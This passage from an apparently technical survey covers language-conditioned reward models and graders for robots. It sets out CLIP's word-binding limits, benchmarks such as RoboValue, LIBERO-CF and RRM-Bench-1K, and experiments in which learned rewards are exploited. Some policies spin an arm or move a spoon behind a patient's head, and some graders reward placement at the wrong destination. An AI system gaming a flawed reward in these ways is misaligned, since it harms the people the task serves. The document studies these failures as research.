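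This design limits the reward to what the first half of the language model has computed, expressed in features that an SAE learned from general text. Training also adjusts the layers below the frozen encoder, so a feature's meaning may drift. Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o name the features once training had finished, which is itself a translation step. GPT-4o labelled one positively weighted feature "ethical considerations", but one of the texts that activated it was "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The feature may partly reward a polite ending, which a user who read only the label would not know.

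For joint spaces, *Sparse CLIP* (2026) builds sparsity into contrastive training instead of adding an SAE afterwards. The features remain shared between images and captions because they have to match one with the other. The model also stays competitive on ordinary tasks. A trajectory encoder trained this way could in principle show which features a sentence and a movement share. Someone would still have to establish what each feature means, and sparsity would not remove a false association from the training pairs.

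Reward code replaces the network's score with a program. Text2Reward and Eureka, two systems from 2023, have a language model write the reward function from a description of the task. For the kitchen robot, the program might subtract a penalty at each moment when the gripper is less than 20 centimetres from the pan. An engineer can read the program and confirm that neither speed nor the state of the gripper affects the score. Eureka also trains policies on many candidate programs and has the language model revise the best ones, which adds a great deal of computation.

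A program needs values for the quantities it mentions. A simulator can supply the exact position of the pan, but in a real kitchen a vision system has to estimate it. Some requests, such as folding a cloth more neatly, have no obvious measurement. When the language model translates the words into code, it must also decide whether "farther from the pan" refers to the pan's centre or its edge, and whether one brief close pass matters. Anyone who reads the program can see those choices, but reading it won't reveal a mistake in the vision system. If that system mistakes the kettle for the pan, every line of the code can be correct while the arm keeps its distance from the wrong object.

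## Whether the words pick out the right object, order and degree

A neural translator can fail at grounding, the link between a word and what it refers to, by mistaking the kettle for the pan. It can also identify every object but confuse their roles, so that "put the cup on the plate" scores about the same as "put the plate on the cup". Or it can register a request for less speed but not how much less. If these errors fade as models improve, developers can mostly wait, but if they come from the translator's design, a larger model of the same design will repeat them.

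### Captions as unordered words

The earliest tests were of CLIP and related models. In 2022, Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced ARO, a benchmark of attributes, relations and word order, and found that these models treat a caption much like an unordered bag of words. Other groups later introduced WhatsUp, which tests spatial relations, and NegBench, which tests negation. Huang and colleagues found similar failures with negated and reordered instructions in games.

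*Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) runs several of these tests on the same models. CLEVR-bind uses simple scenes. For example, when a scene shows a purple cube beside a yellow sphere, the model must reject "a purple sphere". NegCLIP is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on captions with swapped words. The last model in the table is a repair proposed in the paper. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

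| Model | CLEVR-bind | ARO attributes | WhatsUp | NegBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 20.2 | 61.8 | 30.5 | 41.5 |
| NegCLIP | 21.8 | 72.4 | 33.2 | 31.4 |
| Similarity maps | 39.9 | 68.1 | 63.7 | 48.6 |

NegCLIP learned the distinction in the swapped captions it was trained on, but it improved little on the other binding test and got worse at negation. The training data is part of the cause. Captions rarely mention what a picture lacks, as *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out, and a model can reach a low loss by matching words regardless of their arrangement. That paper also attributes the problem to the use of a single vector for each image and each text, which is the subject of Kang and colleagues' proof.

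### An argument that training cannot help

Kang and colleagues asked whether any placement of images and sentences on a unit sphere, scored by cosine similarity, could meet four conditions:

- **Content.** A picture scores higher with the names of the objects in it than with other names, and pictures of the same object lie closer together than pictures of different objects.
- **Attributes.** A picture of a red car scores higher with "red" than a picture of a black car does, and swapping the colours of two objects changes the embedding.
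- **Space.** Moving an object changes the embedding, and pictures that share an arrangement lie closer together than pictures that don't.
- **Negation.** A picture of a car scores lower with "not a car" than with any other text. "Not a car" and "not a dog" are more similar than "car" and "dog", because each of the negated phrases is true of almost everything.

They argue that a space that meets the first condition can't meet any of the others. Write i(·) for the embedding of a picture and t(·) for that of a text. The best place for a picture of a car and a dog, they reason, is as close as possible to both objects and far from everything else, which is the direction of i(car) + i(dog). A red car must stay close to other cars but move a little towards "red", so its embedding is (1 − δ)·i(car) + p·t(red), where δ is small and p depends only on the angle between the object and the attribute.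 If red is equally typical of cars and dogs, p is the same for both, and likewise q for blue. Adding the two objects then gives, up to a change in length,

(1 − δ)·(i(car) + i(dog)) + p·t(red) + q·t(blue)

for a red car with a blue dog, and exactly the same vector for a blue car with a red dog.

In the argument about space, the first of three pictures shares an object's location with the second and a left–right relation with the third. It should therefore resemble both, but in the derivation any increase in one similarity lowers the other by the same amount. For negation, the conditions make the vector for "not a car" the exact opposite of the vector for "car". Reversing two vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged, so "not a car" and "not a dog" end up as similar as "car" and "dog", when they should be more similar.

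The proposed repair keeps CLIP's encoders frozen but replaces the single vector for each input with a map of cosine similarities between every word piece in the caption and every patch of the picture. A small convolutional network then scores the map. Words such as "above" have no patch of their own, so the method gives each a fixed random row in the map. This raised accuracy on WhatsUp to 62.6% when the network trained on synthetic pictures. Fine-tuning CLIP on the same pictures gave 25.5%, and a learned scorer that received only the two finished vectors gave 25.4%. However, the version in the table recognized only 43.7% of flowers in a standard test, compared with 67.7% for ordinary CLIP. Accuracy on long natural captions with swapped nouns also rose only slightly, from 60.2% to 63.8%.

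### Two replies about binding

The proof assumes that the best position for a two-object picture is the only acceptable one. But the first condition only requires present objects to score above absent ones, and many positions do that. In *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, Lo (2026) restated the requirements for recognizing objects and binding attributes to them, and proved that a set of embeddings can satisfy both with as few as two dimensions per object in the scene.

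An encoder can record which colour belongs to which object by multiplying their vectors. Suppose each concept is a list of four numbers: car (1, 1, 1, 1), dog (1, −1, 1, −1), red (1, 1, 1, −1) and blue (1, 1, −1, 1). Adding all four gives (4, 2, 2, 0) whether the car or the dog is red. If the encoder instead multiplies each colour by its object, entry by entry, and adds the two products, a red car with a blue dog becomes (2, 0, 0, −2). A blue car with a red dog becomes (2, 0, 0, 2), which is at right angles to the first result.

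Networks can learn this kind of rule. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) trained pairs of encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes with several objects. Once the data covered enough combinations of concepts, the encoders bound concepts correctly in unseen combinations, and analysis showed that they were multiplying concepts. CLIP had learned something closer to a separate entry for each combination, which makes its image and text encoders unlikely to agree on new ones. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) found that linear classifiers can still identify which attribute belongs to which object from CLIP's image or text embedding alone. So real CLIP embeddings of swapped scenes differ, whereas the proof implies that they would coincide.

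Neither reply covers spatial relations or negation. For binding, though, they move the blame from the space to the training, and Lo calculated how little ordinary contrastive training has to gain from binding. Let π be the probability that the non-matching caption is the correct one with its attributes swapped, and π′ the probability that a random caption happens to use the same words. Ignoring binding then costs a model at most

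(π + π′)·log 2

in average loss, plus a term that is tiny when captions with different words are easy to tell apart. If one non-matching caption in a thousand is a swap and π′ is negligible, the cost is about 0.0007, a thousandth of the loss from guessing. The same arithmetic applies to a robot translator that, like *DAIL*, draws its non-matching instructions at random. A random instruction will seldom be "put the plate on the cup" when the recording shows a cup going onto a plate.

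More data of the same kind leaves that fraction unchanged, so the result supports choosing better training pairs rather than relying on scale alone. Better training may still leave one limit. Lo shows that when an encoder builds a phrase by binding and averaging smaller phrases, each level of nesting divides the difference between a correct and a swapped phrase by the number of parts. With two parts per level, the difference is 0.5 at two levels and 0.25 at three. In simulations with CLIP's 512 dimensions, Lo set the level of interference at 0.44, so only two levels remain readable. The full theorem has one unproved step and applies only to encoders that compose phrases this way.

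### Which translators the limits reach

The geometric argument applies to translators that compress the sentence and the picture separately, such as the CLIP rewards used by Rocamonde and colleagues and by Baumli and colleagues. It does not directly apply to comparative language feedback, which scores the step between two trajectories, because the argument's conditions concern objects in a picture. It also does not apply to reward code, or to video graders such as Robometer and RoboReward, where words and image patches interact over many layers before the model produces a score. But Kang and colleagues note that most newer vision-language systems still contain a CLIP-like model as a core part, and later layers cannot restore a detail that the image encoder has dropped.

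For translators that use single vectors, Lo provides a check that needs no recordings. A picture's scores for two sentences can't differ by more than the distance between the sentences' embeddings, provided the picture's embedding has length 1. If "put the cup on the plate" and "put the plate on the cup" lie 0.05 apart, their scores can't differ by more than 0.05 for any picture. Across 14 models and 4,757 items from SugarCrepe, a benchmark of altered captions, the average distance for each type of alteration correlated with accuracy at 0.99. This supports the view that engineers should examine representations, although the measurement ranked types of error that researchers already knew about. It also can't show which of two well-separated sentences will score higher for a given picture.

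### Changing the instruction while the recording stays the same

A model that escapes the geometric limit can still ground words poorly. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 35 two-armed manipulation tasks, 15 simulated and 20 real. The model scores recordings of successful attempts against the original instruction and four altered versions, which change the object, the action, the placement or a constraint. Its gain is its score at the end of the recording minus its score at the start. The model passes only if the original instruction gives a larger gain than all four altered ones. Random scores would pass one time in five.

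The table gives the percentage of comparisons the original instruction won, with ties in brackets. LIV is an image–text similarity model, RynnValue predicts the time left until completion, and Flora grades partial outcomes and individual steps. ProcVLM estimates progress, and Robo-Dopamine compares pairs of states.

| Model | Object | Action | Placement | Constraint | All four won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
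| Flora | 80.8 (0) | 95.4 (0) | 88.2 (0) | 99.3 (0) | 69.5 |
| RynnValue-4B | 78.7 (0) | 93.5 (0) | 87.5 (0) | 75.5 (0) | 56.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.0 (0.5) | 89.8 (0) | 87.7 (0) | 86.1 (0.5) | 52.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 66.5 (9.5) | 94.2 (0.2) | 86.1 (5.2) | 90.6 (4.8) | 50.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.2 (11.1) | 94.1 (0.3) | 86.9 (5.6) | 90.6 (3.3) | 46.7 |
| Robometer-4B | 54.3 (0) | 84.8 (0) | 71.0 (0) | 72.2 (0) | 29.3 |
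| RoboReward-8B | 35.5 (50.2) | 42.0 (44.4) | 47.1 (41.7) | 62.7 (28.0) | 12.8 |
| LIV | 41.9 (11.0) | 41.1 (0.2) | 46.0 (4.4) | 44.9 (4.1) | 6.2 |
| ProcVLM-2B | 48.5 (12.0) | 57.1 (8.8) | 48.3 (12.6) | 48.4 (8.9) | 14.4 |
| ProcVLM-2B, one demonstration | 80.5 (0) | 83.8 (0) | 84.6 (0) | 80.2 (0) | 51.4 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 8B, one demonstration | 8.7 (72.1) | 20.5 (64.5) | 10.2 (73.1) | 14.1 (70.9) | 1.2 |

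Robometer, the reward model behind the wrong-drawer failures in *CriticHack*, had the median score among the 17 models tested without a demonstration. It preferred the right object only slightly more often than chance. It did much better, at 82.0%, when the alternatives were instructions for entirely different tasks, similar to the mismatched instructions in its training. Every general-purpose model in the test also did worst when the object was changed.

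Ties and losses are different faults. Liu and colleagues call a high tie rate *instruction insensitivity*, meaning that the score stays the same when the requirement changes. Every version of Robo-Dopamine tied in more than half of the comparisons in every category. RoboReward's five-point scale makes ties more likely, but its rubric reserves full marks for attempts that meet every requirement. Robometer and most general-purpose models rarely tied. Their scores changed with the wording, but were sometimes higher for the instruction that the robot had not followed.

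A test of whether the models could tell success from failure would not have exposed either fault. Robo-Dopamine 2.0 8B gave the successful attempt the higher final score in 86.4% of pairs, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 90.4%. The researchers found the faults with behavioural tests alone, but they had to change the words deliberately. This is strong evidence for testing the translator separately, though it is of little help in deciding whether to inspect its internals.

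The effect of a demonstration depends on how the model uses it. ProcVLM adjusted its weights to one demonstration of each task, and its pass rate rose from 14.4% to 51.4%. VLAC-8B receives the demonstration as a reference when scoring, and its pass rate rose only from 13.6% to 18.4%. Almost all of its ties disappeared, but many became losses. Liu and colleagues suggest that Robo-Dopamine anchors its scores to the demonstrated goal so strongly that the instruction has little effect. If so, a demonstration can make a grader look more competent while reducing the influence of the user's words.

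The ranking stayed much the same when the robot or the surroundings changed. Flora passed 68.4% of the time with a different robot and 69.6% in different surroundings. Robometer's rate was 28.6% with a different robot but fell to 20.3% in different surroundings. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate fell to 38.4% and 41.1% respectively. ProcVLM's fell to 45.4% and 39.3%, losing part of its gain from the demonstration. Poor grounding is therefore not limited to one camera setup, and good grounding can carry over to a new robot or new surroundings.

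### Size and supervision

The general-purpose models had no training specific to these tasks, yet they passed far more often than LIV or most of the small specialized graders. This is some evidence that better models could remove these errors, but the benchmark does not compare successive generations of the same model, so it can't show how quickly the errors are shrinking. Within a family, larger models were not consistently better. RynnValue fell from 56.0% to 46.2% between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and TOPReward, which scores the likelihood that a language model will call the task complete, fell from 31.3% to 25.6% between 8 and 32 billion. VLAC and RoboReward each improved by about four points with size.

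Supervision seems to explain more. Robometer-4B passed 29.3% of the time and RoboReward-4B only 9.1%, although both start from the same pretrained model. Liu and colleagues attribute Flora's lead to labels that specify what counts as completing each step. This is plausible, but model size could also contribute, since the version of Flora that Liang and colleagues tested has 27 billion parameters, far more than the other specialized graders in the table.

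Training usually reverses the RoboValue test, in that the instruction stays fixed while the robot does different things. Liang and colleagues built a set of real executions like this, in which the robot chose the wrong object or destination, left out an item, or did the steps in the wrong order. Broken constraints were the hardest case for scores that track an execution moment by moment. General-purpose models noticed a dropped object fairly often, but they lowered the score after a placement at the wrong destination barely more often than at any other time. Robometer responded more often but detected at most half of these errors. Liang and colleagues explain that a wrong placement, unlike a drop, looks like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instruction.

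### The same request in different words

A grounded translator should also ignore differences in wording that don't change the request. *LIBERO-Para* tests this in vision-language-action models. Between 80% and 96% of the failures under paraphrase were planning errors, in which the robot followed an entirely different trajectory rather than performing the right one imprecisely. Neither larger models nor more varied tasks solved the problem, and *LIBERO-Para* recommends training on more varied language, including synonyms and indirect requests. These results concern policies, so they do not show how much paraphrasing would change a separate reward model's scores.

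In a single-vector translator, stability under paraphrase can conflict with sensitivity to word order. "A red car and a blue dog" should lie close to "a blue dog and a red car" and far from "a blue car and a red dog", though all three use the same words. Lo compares each caption with a neutral one that lists the words without pairing them. If the correct and swapped captions both have a cosine similarity of at least 1 − δ with the neutral caption, their scores for any picture can differ by at most 2√(2δ). With δ = 0.02, the limit is 0.4.

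In the text encoders of 18 deployed models, the distance between correct and swapped captions was only about 25% to 35% of this limit. Developers could therefore make these models much more sensitive to word order without making them less stable under paraphrase. NegCLIP, which was trained on swapped captions, came closest to the limit.

### Words of degree

"Slightly slower" and "much slower" name the same property and direction of change but differ in degree. In comparative language feedback, the natural way to represent that difference would be the length of the sentence vector, but the norm penalty keeps every sentence vector near length 1. The vectors for the two phrases therefore can't differ much in length, although this is an inference from the loss that Yang and colleagues did not test.

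The vectors for "much slower" and "slightly slower" could still differ in direction. An encoder might place them at (−1, 0, 0) and (−0.6, 0, 0.8), where no trajectory uses the third axis. The second vector also has length 1 but represents a smaller change in speed. The alignment loss works against this solution because it always falls as the dot product grows and never penalizes overshooting. For a pair in which the arm slows by 0.2, the loss is 0.60 with the first vector and 0.63 with the second, so training pushes "slightly slower" towards the vector for "much slower", even if every pair labelled "slightly slower" differs only slightly.

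The training sentences did not supply the missing information either, because Yang and colleagues' lists distinguished only features and directions. In their simulations, the size of the desired change affected which feature the artificial user mentioned. The program then picked a sentence at random from that feature's list, so any word of degree in it would have carried no information about the size of the change.

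In the simplified kitchen space, suppose the arm's trajectory is at (0.6, 0.5) and the user asks for "slightly slower", which the translator places at (−1, 0). The system that improves trajectories directly has two stored candidates, one at (0.5, 0.5) and one at (−0.4, 0.5). Its search score favours the second by a factor of about eleven, so the user gets a drastic change instead of a slight one. Further comments can correct this, and the learned reward can in principle settle on a moderate speed because it is a neural network rather than a fixed direction. But the user has to correct an overshoot they had already ruled out by saying "slightly".

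The sentence vector depends only on the words, so "be careful" produces the same vector in every context. The user probably wants the arm to move more slowly when it is carrying a full glass, but to keep more distance when it is reaching past a hot pan.

Other designs can take more account of degree and context. For example, *TacStyle* puts styles in order, and *QuickLAP* combines speech with physical corrections. A video grader receives the scene and the words together, so it could also learn that the meaning of "careful" depends on what the arm is holding. But RoboValue has no separate category for degree, so a grader could pass all four of its categories while treating "slightly" and "much" alike.

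## Whether the score follows the task or what usually accompanies it

A grader may give full marks for "put the cup on the plate" because the cup is on the plate, or because the arm has come to rest above a tidy table. Both are usually true in recordings of successful attempts, so training can produce a grader that relies on either, and a test on similar recordings won't show which one it uses. A grader that relies on the resting arm has learned a spurious correlation, because the arm's position usually accompanies success but isn't what the task asked for. The mistake shows only under distribution shift, when the grader is given data in which the two no longer occur together, such as a recording of an arm that comes to rest after dropping the cup.

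Suppose a reward has the form a·x + b·z, where x measures the requested feature and z measures the cue. If x and z are equal in every training recording, the reward is (a + b)·x and the loss depends only on a + b, so more recordings of the same kind can't determine a and b separately. Training gives more weight to the input with larger values. If z = 2x, gradient descent starting with both weights at zero raises b twice as fast as a, and the cue supplies four fifths of the score. If the cue later reverses, so that z = −2x, the reward becomes ax − 4ax = −3ax and ranks every pair of attempts backwards.

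### Three kinds of shift

A change of appearance or embodiment alters the scenery, the camera or the robot's body but not the task. For example, CLIP struggled with MountainCar until the researchers added realistic textures, and some graders scored lower on RoboValue when the robot or surroundings were new.

A change of task or object means that the user asks for something the training data never paired with the scene, or names an object missing from the data. For example, the kitchen may look exactly as it did in training, but the user asks for the kettle instead of the pan.

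The policy under training causes a further shift as its behaviour changes. It moves towards whatever the translator scores highly, so the translator's errors help determine which trajectories the translator has to score next. Developers can prepare for new kitchens and objects by recording some in advance, but they can't record behaviour that no policy has produced yet.

### Why a policy can afford to ignore the words

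There is a formal reason why a model may learn to ignore language, and it is easiest to state for vision-language-action models. Write v for the camera images, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action. The entropy H(ℓ | v) is the average uncertainty about the instruction, in bits, for someone who has seen the images. The conditional mutual information I(a; ℓ | v) is the amount the instruction adds to what the images already reveal about the action. It can be written in two ways:

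I(a; ℓ | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ)

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The inequality holds because the uncertainty about an instruction is never negative. In the first line, H(a | v, ℓ) is the lowest average loss a policy can reach when predicting demonstrated actions from images and words, and H(a | v) is the lowest it can reach from images alone. Ignoring the words therefore raises the lowest reachable loss by at most H(ℓ | v). *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives this derivation and points out that a demonstration contains many images but only one instruction, and that the scene often reveals the instruction. If a drawer is visible, the task probably involves opening or closing it.

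Suppose that in 99% of the recordings from one kitchen the instruction is "lift the pan" and the arm reaches for the pan, while in 1% it is "lift the kettle" and the arm reaches for the kettle. A policy that uses the words can predict the choice perfectly, with a loss of 0. The best policy without them reaches for the pan with probability 0.99, and its average loss is

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 = 0.08 bits.

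The penalty for ignoring the instruction is less than 0.1 bits, compared with 1 bit if the two requests were equally common. But when a user asks for the kettle, a policy that ignores the instruction reaches for it only once in a hundred attempts. Raising the kettle's share of the recordings to 10% would increase the penalty to 0.47 bits, even with the same total number of recordings.

Xu and colleagues conclude that ordinary training ends in a policy that ignores language. The bound shows only that using the words lowers the loss very little, so training does little to correct a model that starts out relying on the scene. A perfectly optimized model would still use the words to remove the last 0.08 bits of loss.

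The same algebra applies to a separate grader if a stands for the mark instead of the action. It explains why developers pair one video with several instructions, as they did for RoboReward and Robometer. With two equally likely instructions per video, H(ℓ | v) rises to 1 bit, so the instruction can add information about the mark. But the grader still needs to use only enough of each instruction to distinguish it from the alternatives in training. If those are entirely different tasks, the grader need not learn to tell one cup from another.

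To measure how well a policy can perform without language, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, compared models trained on images alone with models that also received instructions. RoboCasa and LIBERO are simulated benchmarks of household and tabletop tasks, and the figures are success rates in percent.

| Benchmark | Images and instructions | Images only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 47.8 | 44.6 |
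| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, each scene goes with a single task. LIBERO-Goal sets ten tasks in the same scene, so the images leave log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of uncertainty about the task, and a success rate of 9.8% is about what a policy would get by picking one at random. Most of these benchmarks therefore can't show whether a policy follows instructions. They also don't show that a model trained with instructions ignores them. Testing that requires changing the model's instructions.

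### Other instructions in familiar scenes

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *When Vision Overrides Language*. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, keeps LIBERO's scene layouts but gives the robot a different feasible task. Its 50 tasks include picking up objects that had only been part of the background, choosing other objects, following longer instructions and handling objects absent from fine-tuning. The researchers recorded how often the gripper touched the named object, how often the robot completed the named task, and how often it carried out the task paired with that scene in training. The table gives percentages averaged over the four suites.

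| Model | Touched the named object | Touched the usual object | Completed the named task | Completed the usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

All three models succeed in more than 94% of attempts on the original benchmark. In LIBERO-CF they could still carry out tasks competently, but they often completed the wrong task.

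Unfamiliar objects don't seem to be the main cause. Every model touched the named object more often in the suite with objects absent from fine-tuning (6.0%, 18.0% and 20.7%) than in the suite that simply asked for a different object (2.0%, 6.0% and 11.4%). When the researchers removed the usual object from the scenes of the background-object suite and left the instructions unchanged, the average rate of touching the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and the average success rate rose from 20% to 40%. Removing an object also makes a scene less cluttered, but the size of the gain suggests that the usual object was drawing the robot away from tasks it could partly perform.

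Fang and colleagues then strengthened the influence of the words without retraining the model. Their method, counterfactual action guidance, computes one action from the images alone and another from the images and instruction, and extrapolates from the first through the second:

a = a_images + ω · (a_both − a_images)

Setting ω to 1 gives the ordinary policy. Suppose the images alone would send the gripper 10 cm left, towards the usual object, and adding the instruction reduces this to 4 cm left. Setting ω to 2 doubles that 6 cm shift, so the gripper moves 2 cm right. When a separately trained vision-only model supplied the images-only action, π0.5 touched the named object 46.3% of the time instead of 30.8%, and its success rate rose from 13.2% to 21.7%. The instruction must therefore have had some effect on the original policy, but too little to outweigh the scene. The amplified policy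 still failed in most attempts, so amplification can't replace training data that pairs the same scene with different requests.

### Testing graders on real failures

The corresponding test for a separate reward model needs recordings in which the usual signs of success appear without the task being completed, or the reverse. Liang and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K for this purpose. It has 1,117 videos of learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five kinds of real robot, filmed by up to three cameras. Annotators marked when each part of the task was completed, attempted without success or undone. A program turned these events into a reference score that rises with progress and falls when progress is lost.

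The benchmark groups its hard cases into four contrast suites. The first contains motion without effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper or pressing a switch that doesn't flip. The second contains broken constraints, such as a smooth placement at the wrong destination. The third, lost achievement, shows robots undoing what they had accomplished. The fourth, missing view, shows an execution from a camera that doesn't capture the decisive moment, usually alongside a recording from one that does.

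The researchers tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialized reward models, seven general-purpose vision-language models and one model that chooses among fixed answers. They queried the general-purpose models in two ways. In sequence style, the model received one image per second from the whole video and scored every image. In pair style, it received two neighbouring images and had to indicate whether the task had advanced or gone backwards.

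The reference fell in 1,702 (9.8%) of the 17,381 one-second steps in which it changed, so a predictor that always predicts a rise is right about nine times in ten. Its F1 score is 0.949 for rises and 0 for falls, and their average, called macro-F1, is 0.474. Nine of the 18 specialized models tested with a single camera scored below that, so the F1 for falls alone is more informative. The table gives it for some of the best and best-known models. "Ranking" is the agreement between final scores and actual completion (Kendall's τ), and "time" is the correlation between the score and elapsed time on successful recordings.

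| Evaluator | Reported falls that were real | Real falls reported | F1 for falls | Macro-F1 | Ranking | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, sequence | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 | 0.553 | 0.695 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, sequence | 0.697 | 0.237 | 0.354 | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.929 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, pair | 0.326 | 0.355 | 0.340 | 0.632 | – | – |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.272 | 0.596 | 0.261 | 0.695 |
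| Flora | 0.172 | 0.472 | 0.252 | 0.541 | 0.572 | 0.915 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.214 | 0.554 | 0.473 | 0.832 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 | 0.241 | 0.314 | 0.807 |
| Elapsed time only | – | 0 | 0 | 0.474 | 0 | 1.000 |

GPT-6.1 Sol had the best result, 0.366 in sequence style, but still missed about three quarters of the falls. When it did report one, it was usually right. Pair queries detected more of the falls but raised many more false alarms, so how a developer asks the question changes what the score measures.

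These figures probably overstate how badly the models misread events. About half of the falls (863) come at the end of a failed attempt, when the reference score loses the provisional credit added during the attempt. A grader that never gave that credit would have none to remove, so the test would count its unchanged score as a miss. Another 704 falls follow a drop or a failed release.

Only 54 falls follow a placement at the wrong destination, but they are the most direct test of whether the score follows the instruction. The general-purpose models reported between 4% and 35% of them in pair style and at most 6% in sequence style. Each model's rate was at most 4 percentage points above the rate at which it reported falls anywhere, compared with 10 to 36 points above it after drops and failed releases. In one recording, a robot released a product into the wrong basket, and the score from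 Claude Opus 5.5 rose to full progress.

Robometer's rate was 19 points higher than usual after wrong placements. This was a larger increase than for any general-purpose model, although the best of those models detected falls much better overall. Robometer also detected 55% of the falls that followed the loss of an earlier achievement, while VLAC-Cut, the best specialized model for detecting falls overall, detected only 15% of them. All 66 of these falls come from seven executions, so a few videos could change the ranking.

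### Ranking whole executions

The same models did much better when they only had to compare finished attempts. For each of 28 tasks, Liang and colleagues selected the attempt with the highest final score. This was the most complete attempt 85% of the time for GPT-6.1 Sol and 75% for Flora, compared with 44% for a random choice. When the researchers kept the highest-scoring tenth of all attempts, all of Robometer's selections and 93% of RoboReward's were fully complete, compared with 47% for a random selection.

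A developer can use RoboReward to discard bad demonstrations, but a policy trained on its moment-by-moment score could drop an object without losing reward.

Good filtering also doesn't guarantee that a grader will reject every kind of failure. The suites for missing effects and broken constraints include 34 failed executions. Liang and colleagues counted how many of these received a final score at least as high as the median for completed executions of the same task. The share was 3% (one execution) for Flora, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for Robometer, but 50% for VLAC-Cut and 72% for VLAC-8B.

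Elapsed time seems to explain part of the weakness in moment-by-moment scores. On 131 executions that went backwards at some point or ended unfinished, scores from 17 of the 27 evaluators correlated more strongly with elapsed time than with task progress on most recordings. The median difference between the two correlations was no more than 0.05 for any evaluator, so the scores lean towards time but don't depend on it entirely.

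The instruction did have some effect on the scores. The researchers sometimes gave a narrower instruction that the robot had completed while the full task was unfinished. In sequence style, the general-purpose models scored the narrower instruction higher than the full one in 68% to 90% of these pairs. The four Robo-Dopamine models did so in only 29% to 38%, which fits RoboValue's finding that this family is insensitive to instructions.

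Hiding the decisive view lowered macro-F1 for 24 of the 26 evaluators tested with one camera. None could report that it lacked the evidence to judge. When no part of the task was visible, six of the seven general-purpose models still chose "advanced" on 55% to 99% of steps in pair style, but the prompt offered only two answers. In sequence style their scores stayed nearly constant, which is sensible even though the benchmark counts it as an error. Using three synchronized cameras raised GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 for falls from 0.348 to 0.514 on a subset of 205 clips, so some of the misses came from the single camera view, not the model's understanding.

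The benchmark partly supports the expectation that better models will remove these errors. General-purpose models had the highest F1 for falls, although they were not built specifically to grade robots. But moving to a larger model in the same series changed macro-F1 by between −0.007 and +0.027, and the strongest models were no better than the rest at detecting a wrong destination.

### When training leaves the familiar data

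RRM-Bench-1K contains behaviour from existing policies, none of which learned from the graders under test. Earlier experiments with simpler rewards show what can happen when a policy does learn from its grader. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained small neural networks on 52,326 comparisons between trajectories for each of three simulated tasks. A program labelled the comparisons using the true reward, and the networks received all the information they needed to recover it. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

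| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Each learned reward scored its own bad policy above the good one, so weak optimization can't explain the failures. On the reaching task, the bad policy scored 45.0 on average and the good one 3.4.

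In the feeding task, the true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. In most training trajectories the spoon approached from the front, so the signed difference in position, d, was almost always positive, and −d was a good substitute for the true term, −|d|. When the spoon is 0.2 metres behind the mouth, d is −0.2, so the true term is −0.2 but the substitute is +0.2. The robot therefore learned to move the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head. The network misused a relevant measurement, and removing irrelevant inputs didn't help.

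The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin. High reward correlated slightly with high joint speed in the training data, which gave speed a small positive weight. A small weight does little harm while speeds stay low. If the weight is 0.01, speed adds at most 0.05 to the score when speeds stay below 5, but it adds 5 when a policy spins at 500. Tien and colleagues used saliency maps to trace the spinning to this weight, which supports examining rewards internally, although they did so after the policy had already misbehaved.

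Accuracy on held-out comparisons predicted the resulting behaviour poorly. With noisy preferences, some rewards that were 99.5% accurate produced worse behaviour than others that were 98.5% accurate, and larger reward networks did not reliably help. Penalizing the policy for leaving the training data made the results worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty term too. The χ² penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues did work in a traffic simulator, so this failure counts against only one way of keeping the policy close to the training data.

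These networks had two small hidden layers, no pretraining and no language input. A modern video grader is much more likely to represent "distance from the mouth" as a person would. But the cube experiment shows that adding language does not by itself remove the problem, because the reward still relied on colour even when the language named size. Hwang and colleagues use the term "causal Goodhart" for what happens when a policy optimizes a feature that accompanies good behaviour but doesn't cause it.

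A learned reward that works well for training one policy can also fail when used to train another. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained rewards alongside a policy, repeatedly collecting new comparisons of the policy's current behaviour. They then froze the reward and used it to train a new policy from scratch. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, training the original policy more between comparisons improved its performance but made the new policies worse.

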